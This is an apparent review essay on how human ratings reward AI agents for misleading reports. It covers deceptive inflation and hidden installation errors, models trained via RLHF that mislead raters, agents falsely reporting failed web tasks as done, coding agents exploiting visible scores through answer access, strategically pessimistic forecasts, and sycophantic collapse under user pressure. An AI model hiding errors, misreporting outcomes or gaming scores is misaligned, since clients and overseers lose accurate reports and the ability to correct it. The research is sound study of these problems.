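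A bad result reversed the effect. In the last experiment, 280 people used a dating site that offered each of them a "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photograph. These are the average ratings of the service's value for the two extremes:

| Wait | Attractive match | Unattractive match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 3.24 |
| 15 seconds, progress bar only | 3.05 | 3.23 |
| 15 seconds, visible search | 4.06 | 2.47 |
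| 30 seconds, progress bar only | 3.11 | 2.58 |
| 30 seconds, visible search | 3.42 | 2.10 |

A service that visibly tries hard and still finds a poor match looks incompetent. So *d* can be negative, and an agent that always stressed its effort would lose points on its worst jobs. But an agent usually writes its final report after it knows how the job went, so it could describe its effort when the result is good and keep the report short when the result is bad.

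Buell and Norton showed people effort without explaining why a search had gone badly, so they didn't test whether excuses work. "I tried very hard" and "your old server was badly configured" may have quite different effects after a failure. The excuse about the server gives the client someone else to blame and suggests that a better result was never possible.

AI agents already show their work in a similar way, listing the files they read and the commands they run as they go, and often summarising their reasoning. Gooding and Grefenstette found that satisfaction rose with the time the assistant took to respond, by about 0.18 points for every ten seconds, and by about half a point in troubleshooting. This could be a small labour illusion, or it could equally be that longer and more useful answers take longer to produce. In their television example, the user complains about the delay.

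A display of work can also help the client, who may spot an error in the agent's list of commands. In two field and two laboratory experiments on food service, *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* found that letting customers and staff see each other raised customers' ratings of quality by 22.2% and cut service time by 19.2%. Some of the higher rating was for better service. If an agent spends time on the display at the expense of the work, this is called overjustification in formal models of partly informed raters.

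### When effort stands in for quality

People sometimes judge quality by effort even when they haven't watched the work. Justin Kruger and three colleagues named this the effort heuristic in 2004. They told people that a poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on the same poem, and those who heard 18 hours rated it more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In a second experiment, people compared two paintings, one said to have taken 4 hours and the other 26. They tended to prefer whichever they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts did so as much as novices.

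The third experiment used pictures of medieval armour that had supposedly taken a blacksmith 15 or 110 hours to make. The stated hours mattered more when the picture was blurred. This is a problem for long jobs, because a client who reads a summary of thousands of commands has only a vague idea of the work.

The effect is not fully reliable. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt, from 2023, to repeat the poem and painting experiments. The painting result replicated. The poem result did not replicate at first, and a revised version of the experiment gave mixed results.

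What people infer from effort also depends on what they think good work requires. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) presented some people with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent, which changed what they concluded from the artist's effort. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, even report an "effort-derogation effect" for everyday creative drawings. A client who thinks good engineers find quick solutions might mark an agent down for a long struggle. So exaggerating difficulty, like forecasting failure, raises an agent's grades with some raters and lowers them with others.

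These experiments on effort show that ratings can respond to visible or reported effort, which is one condition for an incentive to exaggerate it. None of them trained an agent, so they do not show an agent learning to exaggerate difficulty for a better rating.

### Checking forecasts against results

Clients need some pessimistic forecasts, and a rule against them would do more harm than exaggerated pessimism does. An honest warning can even improve an agent's rating, as the accuracy gauge may have done for the disappointing email assistant. Developers therefore need to distinguish honest caution from strategic caution, which they can do by comparing many forecasts with what happened later.

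A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Suppose the agent tells each of 100 clients that their job has a 20% chance of losing some records. If the agent is calibrated, about 20 of the jobs should lose records. If only 4 do, the agent has been too pessimistic, because luck alone would produce so few losses less than once in 100,000 tries (assuming that the jobs are independent). Smaller exaggerations take more jobs to detect. If the true chance is 15% and the agent says 20%, it takes about 250 jobs for the gap to be clearly larger than luck would produce.

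The check requires forecasts that include probabilities. A careful engineer who says "allow six hours" may be giving a time that nine jobs in ten will beat, because finishing late would hurt the client more than finishing early. Most of that engineer's errors will be in the same direction, just like those of an agent that overestimates the time so its graders will be pleasantly surprised. If the forecast instead gives a 90% chance of finishing within six hours, about one job in ten should run over. If none of the last hundred jobs with that forecast did, the agent was more cautious than its stated probability implied.

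A good warning can also look wrong because the client acted on it. If the agent warns that records could be lost, and the client makes an extra backup that saves them, the forecast will look too pessimistic beside the perfect result. To avoid penalising the most useful warnings, the comparison should take into account whether the backup was needed, or include only jobs where the client did not act on the warning.

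The agent can also make its forecasts come true. If it predicts six hours for a three-hour job, it can work slowly and finish in six. Its forecast would then be accurate, but the client would be worse off than with an agent that finished early. Developers could detect this by having a different agent, with no stake in the rating, estimate or repeat a sample of the jobs.

Even a consistent pessimistic bias does not prove that an agent is lowering expectations on purpose. It might have picked up its pessimism from cautious engineers, or it might have improved since people wrote its training data and now underestimate itself. The earlier comparison between rated and unrated jobs can test for this, since neither cause depends on whether a job will be rated.

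Developers might also subtract a penalty for inaccurate forecasts from the reward. With the usual squared penalty, the reward would be

*q* + *k*(*q* − *e*) − *w*(*q* − *e*)²

where *w* is the weight of the penalty and, for simplicity, the client expects exactly what the agent predicts. The best forecast is then *k*/(2*w*) points too low. With *k* = 0.5 and *w* = 1, the agent should predict a quarter of a point less than it expects to deliver, and with *w* = 5, a twentieth. A heavier penalty shrinks the distortion but never removes it, because the gain from a slight understatement is proportional to its size, while the penalty is proportional to its square. With assimilating raters *k* is negative, and the same formula gives a forecast that is slightly too high.

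Claims about difficulty are harder to score because they rarely predict anything. In the database job, a grader could see from the agent's logs that the mismatched dates, which supposedly threatened the whole move, took ten minutes to fix. But time is only a rough guide to difficulty. A ten-minute fix can require real skill, and an agent that knew graders checked the time could spend an hour on it.

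## Reports on work the rater cannot fully check

Most clients see only an agent's report or a short log, and either can leave out what went wrong. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training from human feedback rewards when raters see only part of the work. Their model keeps the rater's wants fixed and leaves out expectations, so an agent can gain an undeserved rating only through *b*, the rater's belief about the outcome.

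### Rating what seems to have happened

In the model, *G*(*s*) is the true value to the rater of a course of events *s*, such as everything an agent does on a computer. The rater sees only *x*, the part of *s* that shows up in a log file, and has to guess the rest. *B*(*s*′ | *x*) is the probability the rater gives to each possible course of events *s*′ after reading the log. The apparent value of the job is the average over these guesses:

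*A*(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *x*) · *G*(*s*′)

The rater compares pairs of jobs and tends to prefer the one with the higher apparent value, more reliably when the gap is large. Lang and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on unlimited such comparisons learns *A* instead of *G*, up to a constant that makes no difference. Two jobs with the same log therefore get the same reward, even if what happened in them was different.

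### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and could go on to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. It can stop there, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with error messages switched off. A successful installation adds a line to the log either way. A failed installation adds an error under normal logging but adds nothing when error messages are switched off, so the log then looks the same as if the agent had stopped.

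The drivers alone are worth 1 to the rater, and the drivers with CUDA are worth 11. A visible failure brings the total to −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − *r*, where *r* measures how much the rater dislikes concealment. If *r* = 1 and CUDA installs successfully half the time, a log that doesn't mention CUDA has an apparent value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, because the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

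| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors switched off | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training picks the last policy, even though the rater would be better off with normal logging. The rater already suspects that half of all silent logs hide a failure, but still rates a silent log higher (−2) than one that shows a failure (−4). Hiding errors raises the agent's rating unless the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% here.

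A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the rater thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of hiding a failure. The agent should stop, which has a true value of 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater values at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Installing with normal logging averages −2.5, so training favors it, and the rater ends up 3.5 points worse off than if the agent had stopped.

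When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, training does not lead the agent to the right choice, however suspicious the raters are. The agent should stop, but installing with errors switched off always looks better to raters because it leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success. The agent learns to hide errors if raters are trusting, and to attempt the installation with errors visible if they are suspicious.

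### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define both problems through the rater's mistakes. The overestimation error of a policy is the average amount by which the apparent value of its work exceeds the true value, counting the cases where it falls short as zero. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. They then compare the trained policy with the one that is truly best:

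- **Deceptive inflation** means that the trained policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification** means that it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value.

Turning off the error messages raised the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, so it was deceptive inflation. Attempting the installation that was bound to fail cut the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but lowered the true value from 1 to −2.5, so it was overjustification. The paper also describes a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour explaining, which leaves the adviser better informed and the student without a plan.

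The main theorem concerns cases where training picks a policy that is not truly best, and where the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent value. If events fully determine what the rater sees, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation combined with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with a lower true value is overjustification.

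"Deceptive" has a technical meaning here that doesn't require the agent to intend anything or write a false sentence. The agent in the example only leaves a line out of a log. A log can also mislead the rater when the agent hides nothing. In a second example, an agent may install NumPy, a Python package, and the log shows no message if the installation succeeds. With even odds of success, installing NumPy this way is truly worth 2 points more than not installing it, but the agent never learns to do so. If the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that no message means success, the agent learns to skip the installation. Below 30%, it learns to print a long success log that the rater doesn't want to read, which loses half a point on average.

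The model assumes that raters weigh up possibilities as the formula describes. Lang and colleagues concede that people don't, and expect real raters to make the problem at least as bad. The model also assumes that the rater doesn't know the agent's policy. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors would judge its work correctly on average, and the incentive to hide them would disappear. Finally, the log in the example depends on the state of the computer and not directly on what the agent says. The database agent writes its own report, so it has more control over what the client sees.

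### Raters with three or ten minutes

The theorem doesn't show how large the effect is with real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks and small models with about seven billion parameters. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters with experience in reading tasks had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to run it, write their own tests and decide whether it was correct. The raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

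None of these people supplied the training reward. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and one trained on judgements of arguments about stories. For the programs, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

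| Task and reward | Approval by raters | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in the model's accuracy don't affect it.

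Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their extra errors. The effect was also not limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained.

The programs show how this can happen without any false claim. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, which the model had never seen. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on testing. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's version passed 58.3%. The rater did not catch that the trained model's version was wrong, but the clear structure of the original model's version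 made its mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the other models to mislead raters.

### The missing stories

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The training program cut each story off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story's length. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Because the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models lacked the information to identify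 a correct answer, training could reward little except sounding convincing. In repeated runs, the model learned to give a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the stories with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result depended on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

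The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task or repeat any of the human ratings. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real raters often cannot check long sources. But the original paper presents its set-up as ordinary training and does not mention the cuts.

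A bug in training can't explain the finding about people, because raters who had the whole story still approved more wrong answers from the trained model. The evidence that ordinary training produces a model that misleads raters in this way is much weaker. With the stories cut short, the model was in much the same position as the booking assistant, which could never complete a booking and learned to hide that. When a model could do the task and the reward model could see the source, the model earned more reward by answering correctly.

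A long job contains some work the agent can do and some it can't. The database agent can move the records correctly, and an honest report of that will please the client, but the agent can't supply a feature that the new system lacks. If ratings reward misleading reports only when honest success is out of reach, the place to look for such reports is in the parts of a job that failed.

### Failed tasks that look done

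*PersonaCUABench*, published in October 2026, examines such reports from current agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its 36 action tasks, such as ordering food or sending an offer to a freelancer, take place on copies of real websites, where software can read exactly what the agent changed. A language model plays users of different ages, incomes and levels of expertise. At delivery, the simulated user sees the conversation, the final reply and the titles of any open tabs, and rates the work. It then sees what changed on the site and rates the work again.

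The agents failed 800 of these users' action tasks. At delivery, the simulated users judged 56% of the failed tasks complete. After seeing the changes on the site, they judged 27% complete.

Some of this gap is the agents' doing and some isn't. The researchers looked more closely at 343 failures in which the same model had done better on the task's original, precisely worded instruction:

| Type of failure | Runs | Rating at delivery (1–5) | Judged done | Rating after the check | Judged done |
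|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user had asked the agent to stop early | 138 | 3.69 | 62% | 1.86 | 7% |
| Other failure, inaccurate final report | 75 | 3.47 | 55% | 2.63 | 33% |
| Other failure, accurate final report | 130 | 3.13 | 41% | 2.31 | 24% |

The first row contains hardly any real failures. These users had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent stopped as requested, but the automatic checker marked the task as failed because the agent hadn't sent anything. Among the other 205, satisfaction at delivery was higher when the report was inaccurate (3.47 against 3.13).

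This is an association, because the researchers did not describe the same failed job accurately to some users and inaccurately to others. Agents may misreport more often on jobs they nearly finished, which would get better ratings anyway. The ratings after the check support this explanation. If false reports had raised ratings only by making users believe the task was done, showing users the site should have closed most of the gap, but it only fell from 0.34 points to 0.32. The gap in the share judged done shrank from 14 percentage points to 9, so the false reports may have had some effect. However, even a 14-point gap is about as large as chance would produce one time in twenty with groups of this size, treating the runs as independent.

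The raters were also language models. Two people rated 990 of the outputs at delivery on the same scale. Each matched the simulated user's score in only about 37% of cases, but came within one point in nearly 80%. The model that played the users also labelled the reports as accurate or inaccurate, in a separate conversation. The study didn't train any agents, so it cannot show that higher ratings taught them to misreport. It does show that current agents often give false reports of failed work. The final reply contradicted the outcome in 26% of the 343 action failures, and in 45% of the comparable failures on tasks where the agent had to find information.

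### Pressure to raise a visible score

An agent can sometimes raise a score without doing better work, and a rater may trust that score more than a report. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks in which a simulated user followed progress through one score and kept asking for a higher one. The agents had access to the correct answers used to compute this score. A hidden test showed whether their method had improved.

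In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agent exploited the visible score by using the answers in a shortcut that raised it without improving the hidden test result. (The paper's conclusion says 462, but its abstract and results say 403.) This happened in all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 agents. In a smaller preliminary experiment, the visible score reached 100% in every run while accuracy on the hidden test stayed near 81%. A language model labelled the runs. In a check against human labels, it missed 15 cases of exploitation and wrongly flagged 2, so the true number is probably higher than 403.

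More capable agents exploited the score more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between performance on the hidden test and exploitation after five rounds. The visible scores of some of the models that do the best honest work therefore need the most checking.

Chen and colleagues also varied the user's tone, with four agents and three tasks. On average, the first exploitation came after about 20 rounds when the user was mild and complimentary, about 12 when the user was abusive, and about four when the user demanded a clear jump in the score. Instructions made a larger difference. The agent exploited the score in all 12 runs with the usual instructions, in nine when it was reminded that the answers belonged to a held-out test, and in one when it was explicitly forbidden to use them.

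The pressure came from the user during the conversation, and the agents weren't trained on ratings during the experiment. So the study shows what agents do when a user watches a score and presses for a higher one, but not where they learned to do it. The effect of the ban suggests that most of them could have worked honestly. It also suggests a more innocent explanation for some of the 403 runs, since the user had asked for a higher score and never said that this shortcut didn't count. A client who sees only "accuracy: 100%" is misled in either case.

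### Error, carelessness and rewarded misreporting

Suppose the database agent reports that all records arrived when 200 are missing. The copying tool may have reported success, so the agent made an honest mistake. The tool may have printed a warning that the agent overlooked or left out of a hurried summary. Or training may have taught the agent to report success after a failure because such reports earned better ratings. The client reads the same sentence in each case, but the first calls for a better tool, the second for a more careful agent, and the third for a different reward.

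Several tests can help to tell these explanations apart:

| Test | Error | Careless reporting | Rewarded misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the failure in what the agent had read before it reported | Absent | Present | Usually present |
| Ask the agent afterwards, with the log open, whether the job succeeded | Still says yes | Usually says no | Often says no |
| Repeat the job without a rating, or with a rater who can see everything | Same rate of false reports | Same rate | Lower rate, if the agent notices the difference |
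| Train a copy of the model on ratings given after a full check | Little change | May improve | Large drop |

Each of the first three tests has a weakness. An agent can answer a direct question falsely. A habit that training rewarded may also carry over to jobs without a rating. Similarly, in experiments by Williams and colleagues, an assistant trained only on advice about risky actions made false claims about bookings. Finding no difference between rated and unrated jobs therefore doesn't rule out the reward as the cause.

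The most direct evidence comes from comparing two training runs. Wen and colleagues made such a comparison by also training on true correctness, but the missing stories make it hard to say how much of the difference would appear in a better set-up. The *Machine Bullshit* experiments provide evidence of the second kind, because the shopping adviser's multiple-choice answers suggested that it still had information that its sales talk no longer reported. According to Lang and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a published report on the model's tests and risks, o1 sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important information.

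Researchers would like to detect the difference from the model's internal activity instead of making these comparisons. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that works well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. It separates that model's good programs from its bad ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss a habit that grew out of ordinary rewards, though it is also possible that the model's activity contains no sign of the habit.

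Rewarded misreporting can also be hard to distinguish from carelessness. An agent that never runs a final count of the records won't discover that any are missing, so it can report success without contradicting anything it has read. If clients rate such reports as highly as carefully checked ones, and the count takes time, training favours the agent that skips it. The reward has then caused the false reports, even though each looks like an honest mistake.

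### Checking before rating

A developer can weaken all of these incentives by showing the rater what happened before asking for the rating. This is quicker than a hindsight rating, which waits for the consequences. In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater then has more observations, so fewer courses of events fit them and the apparent value moves closer to the true one. In *PersonaCUABench*, ratings given at delivery ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 62% of the time (counting ties as half). This rose to 76% after raters were shown what had happened.

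The check has to compare the result with what the user asked for. The average rating of the 138 agents that stopped on request fell from 3.69 to 1.86 because the simulated users still had their original instruction to want the task finished. Training on those ratings would teach agents to send the offer without waiting for approval. An honest report of failure must also still earn some credit after the check. Ratings fell by 0.82 points for accurate reports and 0.84 for inaccurate ones, so the check gave agents almost no reason to report accurately.

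Checking was cheap in this benchmark: the simulated users and all the automatic judges together cost about 6 cents per run, compared with about $1.60 for the agents at list prices. But the checks relied on websites whose final state a program could read. For the tasks that asked for information, a user would have had to read the pages the agent cited, and the researchers did not collect ratings after a check. Programs can be even harder to check. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment spent most of their ten minutes testing a single short program and still got 46% of their judgements wrong after training.

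Developers who can't afford to check everything could check a random share *c* of jobs. Suppose a false report of success earns a rating *h* if nobody checks it and *l* if somebody does, while an honest report of failure earns *m*. Misreporting then pays as long as

*c* < (*h* − *m*) / (*h* − *l*)

With ratings of 8, 1 and 4 for *h*, *l* and *m*, the developer would have to check more than 57% of jobs to deter misreporting. A ten-point scale doesn't allow a penalty severe enough to work with fewer checks. If the developer subtracts a separate penalty that brings *l* down to −32, checking just over 10% is enough. But that penalty also applies to an agent that made an honest error, and agents could respond by describing good work as doubtful or by spending hours on proof that nobody needs. The second response, overjustification, may also raise the agent's ratings, since the experiments on visible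 effort suggest that some raters reward effort for its own sake.

Lang and colleagues discuss modeling what a rater believed about work they could not fully check, and correcting the rating for it. In four small simulated tests, this method found the truly best policy in three, while ordinary training failed in all four. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to identify that policy. In the test that still failed, a successful installation left the same log whether or not errors were switched off, so comparing logs could not reveal how much the rater minded this. The method also requires the developer to know what each rater would infer from each log, which is much harder when a client reads a summary of two days' work. Lang and colleagues mention a simpler compromise, which is to combine a few expensive ratings from fully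 informed raters with many cheap ones.

A partial check can also shift the problem to whatever it doesn't cover. The trained model's programs passed the students' tests, for example. If clients always count the database records but never open them, training rewards agents for getting the count right and does nothing to prevent damaged contents. It helps if the agent can't predict the check and, unlike the agents in Chen and colleagues' study, has no access to the answers. For the database job, a separate program could easily compare every record on the old and new servers before the client gives a rating. The same program could confirm that the site was down for three hours, but it couldn't determine whether the agent's forecast of a full day had made three hours seem short.

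## Agreement with the user over long conversations

Clients can hold wrong beliefs even without a false report from the agent. Suppose the client in the database job is fairly sure that nobody needs to rehearse the move on a copy of the data, but the agent's test runs suggest that a rehearsal would catch errors. If the agent adopts the client's view anyway, it is being sycophantic. This differs from shaping the client's beliefs, as the agent does with the gloomy forecast.

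Agreement and high ratings could reinforce each other. If an agent agrees with a client that a rehearsal is unnecessary, the client may become surer of it, trust the agent more, check less of its work and give it a higher rating at the end. If that rating is then used as a reward, training makes the agent more likely to agree on the next job, as it did for the chatbots trained on simulated users' approval. This can only happen if models give in to users during a conversation, their agreement makes people surer, and that certainty raises the rating.

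### Models under repeated pressure

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long models hold a correct position against a user who will not let go. A simulated user began with a question that rests on a false assumption, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. Whenever the tested model held to the correct answer, the simulated user pushed back with a new one-sentence argument, for up to 25 turns. It could choose from 23 kinds of fallacy or simply disagree. A judge model counted a collapse only when the tested model stated the false assumption as a general truth in its own voice. Each model faced 100 such questions:

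| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

(These figures include between two and eight questions per model that it got wrong from the start.)

The totals can only rise, because each conversation stops at the first collapse. Testing whether models wear down therefore requires looking at the conversations still running. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 34% of these during turns 6 to 10, in 21% during turns 11 to 15, and in about 7% during each of the last two five-turn stretches. The other three models were also less likely to collapse after turn 10 than during turns 6 to 10. A longer conversation gives the user more attempts, but later attempts worked less often. This doesn't rule out wearing down, because the remaining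 questions were probably those on which the model was hardest to persuade.

Models resisted better when the question rested on a stereotype instead of a factual error, though between 20% and 62% of the stereotype conversations still ended in collapse. Tang and colleagues analysed collapses where they could read the model's written reasoning, and the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of them. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Training similarly changed what the shopping adviser told customers more than what it could identify as true.

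The simulated user had instructions never to concede. Few clients would argue about a rehearsal for 25 messages, so these rates measure how often models give way to a very persistent user, not how often they give way in practice.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses pressure closer to everyday conversation. In one example, a user anxious about a performance review keeps asking for help justifying manipulated test data. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies. A judge model checks for unearned agreement, praise or blame, but accepts a change of position if the user has given good evidence for it. Eight recent models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios.

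Only 6% of the failures the judge cited were in the first reply, compared with the 20% expected if they were spread evenly over the five replies. But the scripts increase the pressure with each message, so a model could fail late simply because the difficult request came late. Scenarios with serious stakes and a more persistent user were hardly more difficult than trivial ones, which suggests that extra pressure matters less than one might think. The failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built every scenario twice and preferred the version that one of the tested models had failed.

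### One turn against two

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of an earlier answer more directly, by making the same false claim either together with the question or after the model has answered correctly. Across 500 medical questions, five open models accepted the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question and in 6.99% when it came afterwards. "Multi-turn" here means a single challenge, so the result covers the user's second message but not later messages in a long conversation.

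The two percentages also measure different things. A model that gives way after answering has abandoned a correct answer, which may not be true of a model that accepts the claim at the outset. Ping and colleagues note that SycEval, an earlier study using the same collection of medical questions, found more sycophancy when the claim came first.

Citing several fake sources made the models more likely to agree with the user's claim when it came with the question (up from 1.99% to 3.08%), but less likely when it came afterwards (down from 8.69% to 5.67%). In the second case, the models examined the fake sources more closely in their written reasoning. Users were more persuasive in both cases when they claimed to be physicians.

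Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, ran a similar comparison with questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures. These are the average rates at which each model switched to the user's wrong answer:

| Model | Claim made with the question | Claim made after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 37% | 11% |
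| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |

The average rate across the five models fell slightly, from 39% to 37%. Grok gave way much less often when it had already answered, while Claude gave way more often. Islam and colleagues also looked for signs of giving way in the models' reasoning, and found that the second turn increased them sharply only for the pathology slides.

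What the user says may matter more than when they say it. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied attention heads (the components that move information between words) in three small models. The heads that carried a user's stated opinion were largely the same whether the opinion came with the question or after the model's answer, but a bare "Are you sure?" worked through different heads. A client who keeps asking whether the agent is certain may therefore put a different kind of pressure on it than one who says that rehearsals are a waste of time.

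These tests suggest that two days of messages about the database job give an agent many more occasions to agree with the client, but they don't show that the agent becomes more agreeable with every message. None of the tests involves an agent doing a job or ends in a rating.

### What agreement does to people

The simulated users in these tests had no beliefs that could change. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured beliefs and ratings in the same people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, whose published version covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or sided with the Reddit users. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.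 The table gives the difference that the affirming version made, on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

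Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these effects. In the live chat, people rated the quality of sycophantic replies 0.46 points higher, trusted the affirming chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

The imagined conflicts compared agreement with disagreement, so part of the difference may come from people losing confidence when a reply told them they were wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one that took no side. After one conversation about a personal problem, the 391 participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.39 standard deviations higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next. They rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

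A person can become surer from agreement without reasoning badly, if they misjudge how easily the assistant agrees. In a test of eleven leading models, Cheng and colleagues found that the models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51% of Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Suppose someone is 60% sure of being in the right, and the assistant sides with people who are in the right 90% of the time (a made-up figure). By Bayes' rule, its agreement should make this person

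0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.51) = 73%

sure. But if they think the assistant would side with people in the wrong only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 93%. The extra 20 points come entirely from overestimating the assistant's independence.

Some evidence suggests that people overestimate the objectivity of chatbots that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied the supposed source of the reply, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not control how objective the adviser seemed.

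*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments that Rathje and colleagues ran with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 people talked about gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their views, one that questioned them, or one without special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second used GPT-5 and three other political topics with 1,019 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less extreme and less certain.

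These experiments establish the effect for a single conversation, but the loop also depends on certainty lasting or building up. In the longest experiment covered here, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Certainty did not grow over the three weeks, and people with the sycophantic chatbot were not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. They did feel more understood, and this was the only measure taken after each session that increased over time.

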